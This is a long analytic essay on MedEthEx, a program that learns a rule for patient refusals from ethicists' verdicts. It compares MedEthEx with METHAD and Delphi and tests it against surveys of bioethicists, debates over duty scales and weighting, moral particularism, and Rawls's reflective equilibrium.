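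Surveys offer a partial check. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) reports the Views in Bioethics Survey, in which Leah Pierson and colleagues questioned 824 bioethicists in the United States. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (2024), Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala compare these results with those of their own survey of 200 scholars who publish in bioethics journals or help to edit them. The American respondents agreed most strongly that a clinician must not give life-saving care to an adult who is capable of deciding and has refused it. In the other survey, 95% agreed fully or mostly that patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment.

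Bioethicists do not agree on every medical question, however. Räsänen and colleagues report that 87% of the American respondents considered abortion permissible, but only 59% thought that clinicians may help patients to end their own lives. In Räsänen and colleagues' own survey, 33% accepted biomedical research on chimpanzees and other great apes, while 52% rejected it. The MedEthEx team chose a dilemma close to the question on which bioethicists agree most.

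Even there, the surveys give only limited support to the learned principle. They covered whether a doctor may override a refusal, not whether the doctor should raise the subject again. Someone who firmly believes that the religious patient has a right to refuse may still think his doctor should talk to him once more. The surveys also omit the nine cases in which a competent patient's decision is not fully autonomous, which are the only cases where the rule's advice depends on harm and benefit.

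A consensus also depends on who takes part. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 75% of theists rejected voluntary active euthanasia, compared with 3.7% of atheists. *Bioethicists Today* describes American bioethics as far less diverse than the country's population and less diverse than other academic disciplines, so some of the agreement among bioethicists may reflect who enters the field.

### When several ethicists judge one case

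General questions can hide disagreement about particular patients. *Ask a Bioethicist* (The Ethics Dispatch, July 2026) gave three bioethicists the same invented case. A badly injured woman tells a surgeon that she is a Jehovah's Witness and would rather die than receive blood. She loses consciousness before he can properly assess her capacity to decide. Her husband and daughter then say that she joined the faith only recently, was thinking of leaving it, and would want the transfusion. Two bioethicists would allow the transfusion if surgery required it. The third thought it permissible to respect her refusal and look for ways to operate without blood.

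All three accepted that a refusal by a patient with full capacity is binding. They disagreed about whether a head injury, fear and a recent conversion cast enough doubt on this refusal. MedEthEx could not advise on the case, because nobody can try again to persuade an unconscious patient. But in the program's terms, the three would agree on the autonomy clause and disagree about whether honouring her refusal scores +2 or +1. That difference changes the program's advice whenever treatment could prevent harm, so ethicists who share a rule can still get opposite advice from it.

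Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, found a similar disagreement over benefit. They gave a case to two American and two Japanese experts, one physician and one ethicist from each country. A 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease could no longer chew or swallow and kept pulling out her feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her daughter-in-law and grandson disagreed about whether she should have a tube placed surgically. The American pair recommended comfort care only. The Japanese pair recommended giving her a drip and exploring ways for her to eat by mouth.

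All four experts thought that the patient could not decide for herself and that a surrogate should be guided by her wishes. They disagreed about what treatment could achieve. The American physician called tube feeding futile at this stage, while the Japanese physician saw social value in keeping her alive if her family wished it. On a scale like MedEthEx's, the Americans would probably give further feeding a 0 for beneficence and the Japanese a positive score, although the program counts only benefits to the patient.

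Neither exercise measures how often ethicists disagree. The Ethics Dispatch aimed to illustrate reasonable disagreement, and Nagao and colleagues interviewed four men from two countries with different laws on surrogates. The cases do show a kind of disagreement that the team's training could not detect, because the same ethicist scored and judged each training case, so the scores and verdicts always came from one person's view of the patient.

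### Acting only where ethicists agree

Anderson and colleagues responded to worries about disagreement by having their programs learn only from cases on which ethicists agree and leaving the rest to the user. They write that if ethics cannot be made computable even where experts agree, a machine that behaves ethically by itself will be impossible. They would build ethical principles into machines that act by themselves only once ethics experts are comfortable with the results.

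This is a sensible limit on what machines should do. It also answers the objection that a program should not settle questions on which ethicists are divided. But MedEthEx does not keep to the limit, since its finished rule answers every case. A simple change that would bring it closer is to give advice only when every table that fits the verdicts gives the same answer. The program would then advise on 16 kinds of refusal and leave to the health worker the two that no verdict settles.

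That change would not help with disagreement about scores. A nurse who enters +1 for autonomy gets a definite answer, even if half the ethicists in the hospital would have entered +2. The program would need to record how sure she is, or check whether the neighbouring score would change its advice.

The limit is also harder to apply to a machine that acts for itself. An advisory program can give no advice and leave the decision to a person, but a robot that reminds a patient to take medication in effect accepts a refusal if it does nothing. Its designers still have to choose what it does when ethicists disagree, and the cases on which ethicists agree may not help with that choice.

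People agree most readily about easy cases, which do little to show where a threshold lies. Suppose ethicists agreed on only two refusals that are not fully autonomous. They would try again to persuade a frightened patient who will probably die, and they would accept the decision of a patient who has nothing to gain from treatment. These verdicts would rule out 21 of the 175 possible tables. If they also agreed to accept the religious patient's refusal, 18 tables would remain, and the advice would still be undetermined in seven of the 18 cases. All seven concern patients whose decision is not fully autonomous and who have something at stake, though less than the frightened man. Health workers are most likely to want advice about these patients.

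The team's four cases avoid this problem because three of them lie much closer to the thresholds, but a consensus is also least certain for those three. A reasonable ethicist might well accept the cancer patient's refusal on the ground that a few extra months do not justify arguing with a dying man about his diagnosis. If ethicists are divided about this case, the team's own standard excludes it from the training set, and the remaining verdicts would barely constrain the rule for harm. To learn exact thresholds from a consensus, the program needs cases that are near the thresholds and on which people agree. The team did not show that its cases meet both requirements.

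### More cases and more judges

Two later systems learned from more judgments than MedEthEx did. METHAD, built in Munich and published in 2022, advises on several types of clinical dilemma. Delphi, built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, judges everyday situations that users describe in their own words. Liwei Jiang and colleagues described it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

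| | MedEthEx | METHAD | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 4 or 5 cases | 69 cases | About 1.7 million |
| Source of the judgments | The team's ethicist, drawing on one book | Casebooks and the institute's ethics team | Crowd workers, mostly in the United States |
| What the system learns | If-then clauses | Weights in a small network | A large language model's internal settings |
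| Agreement on cases left out of training | Not tested | 75% | About 93% |

The last row is not a ranking of the systems, because METHAD's figure concerns difficult medical decisions, while many of Delphi's test items were easy, such as whether it is rude to ignore a friend's phone call.

### METHAD's 69 cases

METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something people can name, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the principle of autonomy. Meier, Hein and colleagues explain on the project's web page, *METHAD*, that each node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and an S-shaped function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. This repeats for several rounds until the values settle. A final node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

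A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into a new generation with occasional random changes, and repeats. *METHAD*, a project page from the Munich institute for ethics in AI (IEAI), says that the project used situations where people agreed on which resolutions were permissible. MedEthEx also began from cases of this kind.

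Most of the cases came from published casebooks. When a book gave no preferred solution, the institute's ethics team entered the decision that a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. The builders trained the network on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this with three different splits, training ten networks for each. Meier and colleagues counted any value of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat, and report that the networks agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The average distance from the ethicists' answer was 0.11 in training cases and 0.23 in test cases.

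The gap between those figures is the most useful thing METHAD adds. It means the network had partly fitted the particular cases it trained on, which is unsurprising when about 46 cases are used to set 54 connection weights. MedEthEx also matched all its training cases, but without a test nobody could tell how well it would do on new ones. Even the 75% may overstate how well METHAD handles new cases. The builders added variants of their cases that differed in a single value, and balancing the splits by type of case would not stop one variant from landing in the training set and another in the test set.

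METHAD's larger set of cases solved some problems. It covers treatment of children, patients who cannot decide and requests for futile treatment, as well as refusals. Its builders could also see where the program failed and add cases to correct it, as they did when it gave too little weight to refusals by competent patients. But, much as in MedEthEx, people who already knew the right answer picked the examples that would teach it to the program.

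Adding more cases also did not settle whose judgment the program had learned. Casebooks include the judgments of more people than one project's ethicist, but the Munich team still filled the gaps with its own predictions of what a committee would say. The graded output improves on a bare verdict because the user can tell from a recommendation of 0.52 that a case is close, though not why. Ethicists might be divided about such patients, or the network might never have trained on anyone like them. Meier and colleagues think a robust version would need hundreds more cases.

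### Delphi's 1.7 million judgments

Delphi uses a language model instead of duties and scores. Its builders took a model they had already trained on questions about everyday common sense and trained it further on existing collections of moral judgments. A user types in an action, and the program replies with a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". It can also compare two actions.

Because of Delphi's scale, nobody has to decide in advance which three facts matter, as someone did for MedEthEx. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. A program with a fixed list of duties can make such distinctions only if a person first translates each situation into the right numbers.

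Delphi's large training set did not make it reliable when the wording was unusual. After its builders put it online in 2021, users found they could get it to approve of genocide by adding that this would make everybody happy. Very few people would accept that answer, so disagreement among the judges cannot explain it. The program had apparently learned that phrases about happiness usually go with acceptable actions. MedEthEx cannot make this mistake because it does not take descriptions as input. When it does go wrong, an ethicist can find the clause responsible and correct it with one new case, whereas Delphi's builders cannot point to a single rule behind a verdict.

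Delphi also reproduced some of the prejudices in its training data, including unfavourable judgments about minority groups. Collecting more judgments from similar people reduces random error but does not remove an opinion that many of them share.

Answers from the public also cannot replace the ethicists' judgments that the Andersons and Armen wanted. *Bioethicists Today* found that American bioethicists are more likely than the public to consider abortion permissible, and less likely to approve of compensating organ donors. On such questions, a program that predicted the public's answer perfectly would often contradict the bioethicists. Collecting more answers from the public would make the program's estimate of public opinion more exact, but no closer to the bioethicists' views.

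## Whether the duty scales are arbitrary

MedEthEx learns from whole numbers between -2 and +2, and the team fixed that scale before the first training case. Collecting more verdicts cannot repair a faulty scale, because each new verdict reaches the program in the same kind of numbers. A critic can ask three questions about them:

- **Why five levels?** Each duty could have had three levels, or nine.
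- **Why equal steps?** The program subtracts levels, which treats the step from no harm to some harm as equal to the step from some harm to severe harm.
- **Why the same numbers for different duties?** Nobody has shown that a 2 for beneficence matters as much as a 2 for autonomy, or that the two duties share a unit.

### How many levels the verdicts need

Anderson and colleagues stipulate the five levels without arguing for them. The format is familiar from questionnaires.

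The ethicist's verdicts give some idea of how many levels this dilemma needs. Beneficence needs both "somewhat" and "significantly" because, with only one grade of benefit, the virus patient and the man with the facial growth would have identical scores, and no rule could give the opposite advice the ethicist wanted in the two cases. Autonomy needs all three of its levels because the religious patient and the frightened one differ only in autonomy.

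The non-maleficence scale has more levels than it needs. The finished principle always gives the same advice for severe harm as for some harm, so merging these two levels would reduce the 18 cases to 12 without changing any advice.

The line between no harm and some harm matters much more. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would bring little or no benefit, moving from no harm to some harm changes the advice from accepting the refusal to trying again to persuade the patient. "Some harm" could cover anything from a day of nausea to the months of life the cancer patient stands to lose. A finer scale would let an ethicist set the threshold between these, but it would need more verdicts. Adding one grade each for harm and benefit would raise the number of cases from 18 to 32.

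### Order and distance

On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, the numbers give only an order. First and second place differ by 1, as do second and third, but the winner may have been a minute ahead while the next two runners finished almost together. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. For example, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

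One way to test a statement about an ordinal scale is to replace the numbers with others in the same order. If the levels 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1 and 10, "severe harm is worse than some harm" remains true, but "severe harm is as far from some harm as some harm is from none" becomes false. The team's definitions use words such as "some", "severe", "somewhat" and "significantly", which establish the order of the levels but not the distances between them, so subtracting one level from another is suspect.

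Within the refusal dilemma, the subtraction causes no problem, because each difference comes from only one pair of levels and serves merely as a label for that pair. If the team had used -50, -1, 0, 3 and 10 for non-maleficence instead of -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, the differences in favour of trying again would have been 0, 4 and 60 instead of 0, 2 and 4. Their order would be the same, and a minimum of 1 would still separate no harm from the rest. The other duties work the same way, provided the thresholds are adjusted to match the new numbers.

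Outside the 18 cases, different pairs of levels can produce the same difference. If the frightened patient's doctor had to choose between accepting his refusal and treating him by force, force would score -2 for autonomy and accepting would score +1, a difference of 3. Accepting the religious patient's refusal (+2) rather than talking to him again (-1) also gives a difference of 3. MedEthEx cannot distinguish these comparisons. The autonomy clause covers both, so it recommends accepting both refusals.

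Suppose the team had coded the acceptance of a fully autonomous refusal as 3 instead of 2. The levels would keep the same order, and a program trained on the same four verdicts would give the same advice in all 18 cases. But its harm clause would apply even when autonomy weighed against it by up to 3 instead of 2, because the religious patient's case would now rule out only a difference of 4. The harm clause would then support forcing treatment on the frightened man, while the autonomy clause would still support accepting his refusal. Whether the program can give a clear answer about forced treatment therefore depends on this choice of number, even though the choice doesn't change its advice on the dilemma it was built for.

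### Comparing one duty with another

The third question largely doesn't arise for MedEthEx's clauses, because each bound concerns a single duty and the program never adds levels for different duties together. If the team had multiplied all the harm levels by 10, the thresholds for harm would have changed but the advice would have stayed the same.

Some readers have assumed that the program adds up an action's duty scores. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, discuss EthEl, the Andersons' robot for reminding patients to take medication, which uses the same principle. In their example, a patient can safely wait for her pill. Reminding her scores 0, 0 and -1 for the three duties, and leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2. They total the scores and conclude that EthEl should leave her alone, because 2 is more than -1.

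Simple addition agrees with the ethicist on only two of MedEthEx's four training cases, the cancer patient and the man with the growth. It ties on the virus patient and favours trying again by 5 points with the religious patient. It also conflicts with Lucas and Comstock's own understanding that EthEl never overrides a fully autonomous decision.

This objection is a bigger problem for the team's claim that its principle supports Ross than for the program. The claim depends on "some harm" and "some benefit" being about the same size. In the training cases, "some harm" meant dying months earlier, while the virus patient's "some benefit" meant relief from a few symptoms. Someone who gave harm and benefit equal weight could still think the lost months matter more than the symptoms.

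### Are fixed weights too weak?

A program that adds up levels for different duties must set how much a level of one duty counts relative to a level of another. Linear weighting, which the team thought too weak, does this with fixed weights. Given the team's scores, two of the four training cases are enough to rule out positive weights, and all four together rule out weights of any kind. Each row below gives the differences in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in order, as the right action's level minus the other action's.

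| Patient | Duty differences | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious objection | (-4, -4, 3) | 2 | (-8, -8, 6) |
| Virus | (0, -2, 2) | 2 | (0, -4, 4) |
| Incurable cancer | (2, 2, -2) | 4 | (8, 8, -8) |
| Facial growth | (0, 4, -2) | 1 | (0, 4, -2) |
| Sum | | | (0, 0, 0) |

If a set of weights matched the ethicist's verdicts, the weighted total would be above zero for every patient. Multiplying a patient's differences by a positive number would keep that total above zero, so the sum of the four totals would also be above zero. But the multiplied differences add up to zero for each duty, so that sum is zero whatever the weights are. No weights can therefore match all four verdicts, not even negative ones, which would count a duty against the actions that fulfil it.

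Recoding autonomy is enough to make weights work. Suppose accepting a refusal scored +2 for autonomy when the decision is not fully autonomous and +12 when it is, instead of +1 and +2. Leave every other level alone, and give non-maleficence a weight of 2 and the other two duties a weight of 1. Harm and benefit then favour trying again by the following number of points:

| | No benefit | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
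|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Some harm | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Severe harm | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Autonomy favours accepting by 13 points if the decision is fully autonomous and by 3 if it is not. Thirteen is more than any number in the table, so the health worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal. Three is more than only the 0 and the 2, so she should accept the other refusals when treatment could prevent no harm and would bring at most some benefit. These are the finished principle's verdicts in all 18 cases. (The calculation is not the team's, but it uses only their published scores and verdicts.)

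The recoding keeps the levels in the same order, and the team's definitions specify only that order. They therefore give no reason to prefer the coding that makes weights fail over the one that lets them work.

The original levels would even work if the score for trying again included a fixed bonus. With weights of 2, 1 and 10 and a bonus of 17 points, the margins are the same as with the recoded levels. Machine-learning programs that use weighted sums often include such a constant, but this one would be useless in other dilemmas because it belongs to one action.

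Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, met the same difficulty when they tried a weighted sum on six patients from the MedEthEx papers. They gave autonomy a weight of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52, and used levels half the size of MedEthEx's. The sum matched the experts' verdict on five patients but not on the religious patient with the deadly infection, for whom accepting scored about -0.3 and trying again 0.76. They then added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that maximally satisfies autonomy.

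Pontier and Hoorn acknowledged that their need for this rule supports the team's claim about linear weights. But the bonus has the same effect as a recoding. In MedEthEx's units, it raises the value of accepting a fully autonomous refusal from +2 to +6.

Their formula agrees with MedEthEx in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is one of the two cases that the ethicist's verdicts leave open. In that case, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and treatment could prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. The formula gives accepting the refusal a score of 0.13 and trying again a score of -0.13, but MedEthEx's advice is to try again.

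### What the clauses do better

Weights of 2, 1 and 1 work with the recoded levels only because harm and benefit go no higher than 2. If harm had a third grade, the reasons for trying again could total 16 points, more than the 13 for full autonomy, so the 12 would have to rise to at least 16.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise an objection of this kind against the Andersons by name. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for a fraud she did not commit, because this will placate the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must score -10,001 to rule out the false testimony. If only one shareholder gains, -2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should be worth so much more when more people stand to profit from violating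 it.

This is a strong objection to adding up benefits, which MedEthEx does not do. It scores the shareholders' gains at +2 at most, however many shareholders there are. Suppose framing the manager scores -2 for autonomy and leaving her alone scores +1. The difference of 3 satisfies the autonomy clause, which has no condition on benefit, so leaving her alone is the right action. A clause can protect autonomy from any amount of benefit without needing ever larger numbers. This is a better argument for clauses than the claim that weights cannot fit the refusal cases.

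The protection still depends on a debatable score. Someone might reasonably rate leaving her alone as 0 for autonomy, because the company is not acting on any wish of hers. The two actions would then differ by only 2 on autonomy, so the autonomy clause would no longer apply. The harm clause would support leaving her alone, because prison would harm her severely, but the benefit clause would support framing her. Under the four-case rule, each action would supersede the other.

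### The score that decides nine cases

In the nine cases where accepting scores +2 for autonomy, that score alone determines the advice, and the health worker's answers about harm and benefit have no effect.

Patients understand their illness to varying degrees, and nearly everyone is under some pressure. The team's definition requires "sufficient" understanding and freedom, and deciding what is sufficient takes moral judgment. In half of the 18 cases, that judgment settles the dilemma before the program applies its rule.

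Pontier and Hoorn ask whether the religious patient is free of external constraints, since a religious leader may be putting pressure on him. They also question whether any patient can be fully autonomous. If none can, the nine cases never arise, and the advice for the religious patient changes to trying again.

This does not make the score arbitrary. The norm that a patient's free and informed refusal is binding has wide support, and a doctor can give reasons for thinking that a particular refusal is free and informed. But the program can't help her decide whether it is, and its agreement with ethicists in these nine cases depends on her judging the refusals as they would.

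### Whether a duty's force depends on the case

Using fixed weights also means assuming that a given level of a duty counts for the same amount in every case. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this assumption and defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of Dancy's examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library.

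In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) challenged the related assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each relevant factor. Wholes are often not the sum of their parts, and *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of tasty ingredients that combine into a disgusting dish.

Kagan criticised a common style of argument, in which a philosopher compares two cases that differ in one factor and, if the verdict changes, concludes that the factor matters in general. The virus patient and the man with the facial growth are such a pair, because their scores differ only in benefit. Comparing them doesn't show that a large benefit matters in every refusal, because under the finished principle it makes no difference when the decision is fully autonomous. The clauses can therefore express one kind of dependence on context, in which autonomy determines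 whether harm and benefit affect the advice at all.

But the verdicts cannot show that harm has lost its force in those cases. A holist might say that the religious patient's likely death gives his doctor no reason to keep arguing with him. A defender of weights would say that it gives her a strong reason, but that autonomy outweighs it. Both would advise her to accept his refusal, and the recoded sum produces all 18 verdicts by outweighing alone. To tell the two views apart, an ethicist would have to judge more than which action is right. The ethicist could say, for instance, whether the doctor has something to regret, as Ross would expect her to.

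Moral particularists doubt that ethics has exceptionless principles. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) divides their view into two claims, that no finite formula can capture when a fact gives someone a reason to act, and that none can capture how the reasons in a case combine. MedEthEx needs both kinds of formula. Its interface turns facts about the patient into levels, and its clauses turn the levels into a verdict.

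The first claim may be the bigger problem for the program. Prolonging life usually prevents harm, but for a patient in hopeless suffering it may not. Pontier and Hoorn raise this doubt when they discuss euthanasia. They point out that a fully autonomous request to die would have the same scores as the religious patient's refusal, although many countries allow the refusal and forbid active euthanasia. The levels do not distinguish letting a patient die from killing one. A human scorer could account for the difference by entering other numbers, but she would then be supplying the sensitivity to context herself.

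Jun Kyung You's student essay *Moral Artifacts* (2019) uses particularism against machine ethics in general and cites MedEthEx as an example of relying too heavily on principles. The essay treats moral principles as exceptionless commands such as "thou shalt not kill". That description doesn't fit the program's duties, each of which can give way to another, but it does fit the finished decision principle, which allows no exceptions within the type of dilemma it covers.

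Holism is compatible with weighing. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that a model based on scales can allow a reason's weight to vary with context. That would preserve the idea of balancing duties, but it would not help a program that has to learn from four cases. If the weight of harm can change from patient to patient, the program can infer little about one patient from a verdict on another unless it can also account for what makes the weight change.

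### The pain-score reply

Lucas and Comstock take seriously the worry that moral values cannot be expressed as numbers. In their example, John arrives 15 minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George would be offended, and a larger sum would not help, because John does not seem to understand what friendship is.

They reply that every attempt to build ethics into a machine has to put numbers on values, including their own proposal for a utilitarian program that looks for actions with good enough consequences. They also compare the task to a doctor's request to rate pain from 1 to 10. Patients find the question frustrating because they have nothing to compare their pain with, but after some thought most can give a number or a range, such as "between 4 and 6". People may resist putting numbers on moral values for the same reason, and may also be able to do it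 after some thought.

The comparison with pain ratings fairly answers anyone who thinks such numbers are meaningless. A patient who rates their pain 7 one day and 4 the next gives the doctor useful information. Similarly, an ethicist can sensibly rate one harm as severe and another as mild, and the refusal dilemma requires only this kind of ordering.

The comparison with pain scores is a weaker answer to the other two questions. A patient who can rank her pains may not know whether going from 2 to 4 is as large a change as going from 6 to 8. Pain scores also measure one kind of experience, whereas a weighted sum trades duties off against one another. A closer comparison would be asking a patient how many points of nausea are as bad as three points of pain. She might be able to answer, but not from the two scores alone.

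Lucas and Comstock's patient can also give a range of levels for a duty, whereas MedEthEx accepts only a single level. Later programs face similar complaints about their inputs. Coin and Dubljević (2022) point out that METHAD requires its users to enter several subjective numbers.

### What the Andersons conceded

The Andersons came to regard the fixed scales as a limitation. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, they describe ethicists as rating "the assumed duties within the range stipulated". They later wrote that their earlier work had assumed particular duties and ranges for their levels, and that this biased the learning algorithm towards those duties and ranges.

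In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) turned to learning the duties as well as the decision principle through dialogue with ethicists. Their next program, GenEth, starts with no duties or levels. When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it prompts an ethicist for a new feature or a wider range of levels.

This answers the question about five levels well, because each duty gets only as many levels as the verdicts require. It does not justify treating the steps between levels as equal, which the new program still does when it subtracts one level from another.

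The scores also depend partly on the verdicts. An ethicist may raise a benefit from 1 to 2 because she has noticed a real difference between two patients, or only because the change lets her keep both verdicts. She could instead decide that one verdict was wrong. The program can detect the conflict, but she has to judge which change is justified.

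## Whether the method is reflective equilibrium

The Andersons and Armen modelled their method on the work of John Rawls. In their 2009 article, the Andersons describe Rawls's approach as generalising from intuitions about cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating until a principle agrees with intuition. They call the approach "reflective equilibrium" and cite a paper from 1951.

That paper does not contain the term "reflective equilibrium". Rawls later gave that name to a method that lets people change their verdicts as well as their principles, whereas MedEthEx changes only its rule.

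### Rawls's procedure of 1951

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is, at least in some cases, a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests. He compared this task to that of inductive logic, which is to find reasonable criteria for judging how well evidence supports a theory.

Rawls's procedure starts with competent judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, keep an open mind and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. Rawls did not require any training in ethics. He also did not define competent judges by the principles they accept, because their agreement with those principles would then prove nothing.

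Only some of these people's verdicts count as considered judgments. Rawls set seven conditions:

- The judge has no reason to fear the consequences of the verdict.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not especially difficult one.
- The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain.
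- Other competent judges reach the same verdict in similar cases, and do so at different times.
- The judge does not reach the verdict by systematically and consciously applying ethical principles, though a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises" is allowed.

The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. The principles have to be in ordinary language, and there should be as few as possible.

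Finally, the principles have to pass four tests:

1. They match the considered judgments of many people about many kinds of case, so that individual quirks tend to cancel out.
2. Competent judges come to accept them after free discussion.
3. They settle difficult questions, including new ones, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable.
4. When they conflict with some considered judgments, people decide on reflection that those judgments were mistaken.

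Rawls illustrated the fourth test with blame. People often blame someone for character traits that the person could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When told that this breaks a rule they accept, people frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

### The team's verdicts as considered judgments

MedEthEx automates the search for an explication, and it succeeds by Rawls's definition because its rule reproduces every verdict in its training set. Its narrow subject doesn't count against it, since Rawls expected satisfactory explications to cover only limited areas at first. He thought ethics had to "work its way piece by piece".

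The journal article's rule does less well on simplicity, since it has four clauses for four patients and Rawls saw nothing to gain from a separate principle for each case. The team's one-sentence summary in English is simpler, and in that respect a better explication.

The bigger difference is in whose verdicts are used. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons write that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas, and that expertise comes from long and deep thought about ethics. Rawls thought normal intelligence was enough, and his seventh condition makes expertise a possible drawback. An ethicist is more likely than other people to reach a verdict by applying a theory, and a verdict derived from a principle cannot support that principle.

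This is a problem for the case of the religious patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic. The team justified accepting the refusal by the duty to respect fully autonomous decisions, and the autonomy clause the program learned from the case is essentially the same principle. The team could reply that respect for such refusals is a common-sense rule of the kind Rawls allowed. The other three verdicts in the journal article are better evidence, because no familiar principle implies that a doctor should argue with a man about a facial growth but not about a virus. But the ethicist described all four cases in terms of duties before the program learned from them.

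One way round the problem is to ask people who have no theory. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a proposal to do this by using the public's verdicts on particular cases. Philosophers would still develop the theories, but they would test their principles against judgments they had not shaped.

### From the 1951 paper to reflective equilibrium

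Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, traces the term "reflective equilibrium" to section 4 of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He adds that the book's account differs in substance as well as name from the one in Rawls's 1951 paper.

The idea behind reflective equilibrium came from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who applied it to reasoning in 1955. He held that people justify a rule of inference by its fit with the inferences they accept, and that they should give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. For example, someone who expects tails after five heads may drop that expectation on seeing that it breaks the rule that each toss is independent.

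In ethics, reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, agreement requires the beliefs to be consistent and some of them to support or explain others.

The same entry gives an example of a judgment that changes. Many people at first think that rationing medical care by age is as wrong as rationing it by race. They may then notice that people age but don't change race, so a rule that treats the young and the old differently can treat everyone alike over a whole life. Some people conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

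Rawls distinguished two forms of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person looks for principles that fit their existing judgments, changing those judgments only to smooth out some irregularities. One person may arrive at a utilitarian view this way and another at a Kantian one. The narrow form describes each person's view but does not show which view anyone should hold.

In the wide form, people also consider the alternatives to their own view and the philosophical arguments for each. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift" as a result. He thought this was the form that matters in moral philosophy, though he only began using the words "narrow" and "wide" a few years later.

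Daniels gave the wide form its most influential defence in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979, reprinted in 1996). He argued that a match between principles and judgments is not enough to justify either, because the judgments may reflect only a person's class, self-interest or historical accident. He therefore added background theories, such as accounts of what a person is or what morality is for, which have to support the principles on partly independent grounds. If these theories merely restated the judgments that the principles already fit, they would provide no further justification.

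Mikhail objects that this is not quite what Rawls meant, since Rawls also saw the method as a psychological study of people's sense of justice. Verdicts can change on both accounts, so the dispute does not affect the comparison with MedEthEx.

### What the program can revise

| | Reflective equilibrium | MedEthEx |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Open to revision | The program revises it |
| Verdict on a case | Open to revision | Fixed |
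| List of duties | Open to revision | Fixed |
| Description of a case | Open to revision | Fixed once someone enters the duty levels |
| Rival theories | Considered in the wide form | None, as the team rejected utilitarianism before training |

When a verdict conflicts with the rule, MedEthEx always changes the rule. It therefore falls short of even narrow reflective equilibrium, which allows a person to correct an irregular verdict.

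Sometimes the program cannot match an ethicist's verdicts. Suppose an ethicist would accept the refusal of the frightened patient, who will probably die without an antibiotic, but would try again to persuade the cancer patient, who stands to lose a few months. Neither patient's decision is fully autonomous. Any clause that supports accepting the frightened patient's refusal (with duty differences of -4, -4 and 2) also supports accepting the cancer patient's (-2, -2 and 2). No rule that the program can write agrees with both verdicts, so its training cannot finish.

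A person seeking reflective equilibrium would treat such a conflict as a reason to think again. The ethicist might decide that she deferred too quickly to the first man's fear, or that the second man should be left in peace. She might also realise that she was responding to something the scores leave out, such as how badly the first man panics whenever a doctor raises the subject.

She can do all of this outside the program and then train it again. Changing one verdict could affect several cases. Suppose she keeps the other three verdicts in the journal article but decides that a few extra months do not justify arguing with the cancer patient. If weaker reasons for trying again never count more than stronger ones, the advice changes from "try again" to "accept" in two of the 18 cases, the cancer patient's and the one with the same harm but no benefit at stake. Her verdicts would no longer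 settle two more cases, in which treatment could prevent severe harm but would bring little or no other benefit.

An ethicist who used MedEthEx in this way could reach reflective equilibrium. But Anderson and colleagues do not report that their ethicist changed any verdict after seeing the rule.

The Andersons' later plan for a program that can add duties or levels moved partway toward reflective equilibrium, because it allows the duties and the scores to be revised. But when two cases have the same scores and opposite verdicts, the Andersons do not consider the possibility that one of the verdicts is wrong.

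MedEthEx is still useful to someone following Rawls. Rawls wrote that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery" for moral principles, and that his paper was best read as a way of justifying decisions, set out in reverse. Once people have supplied the duties, scores and verdicts, MedEthEx is a mechanical method of discovery, though it leaves the justification to people.

### What a fuller program would need

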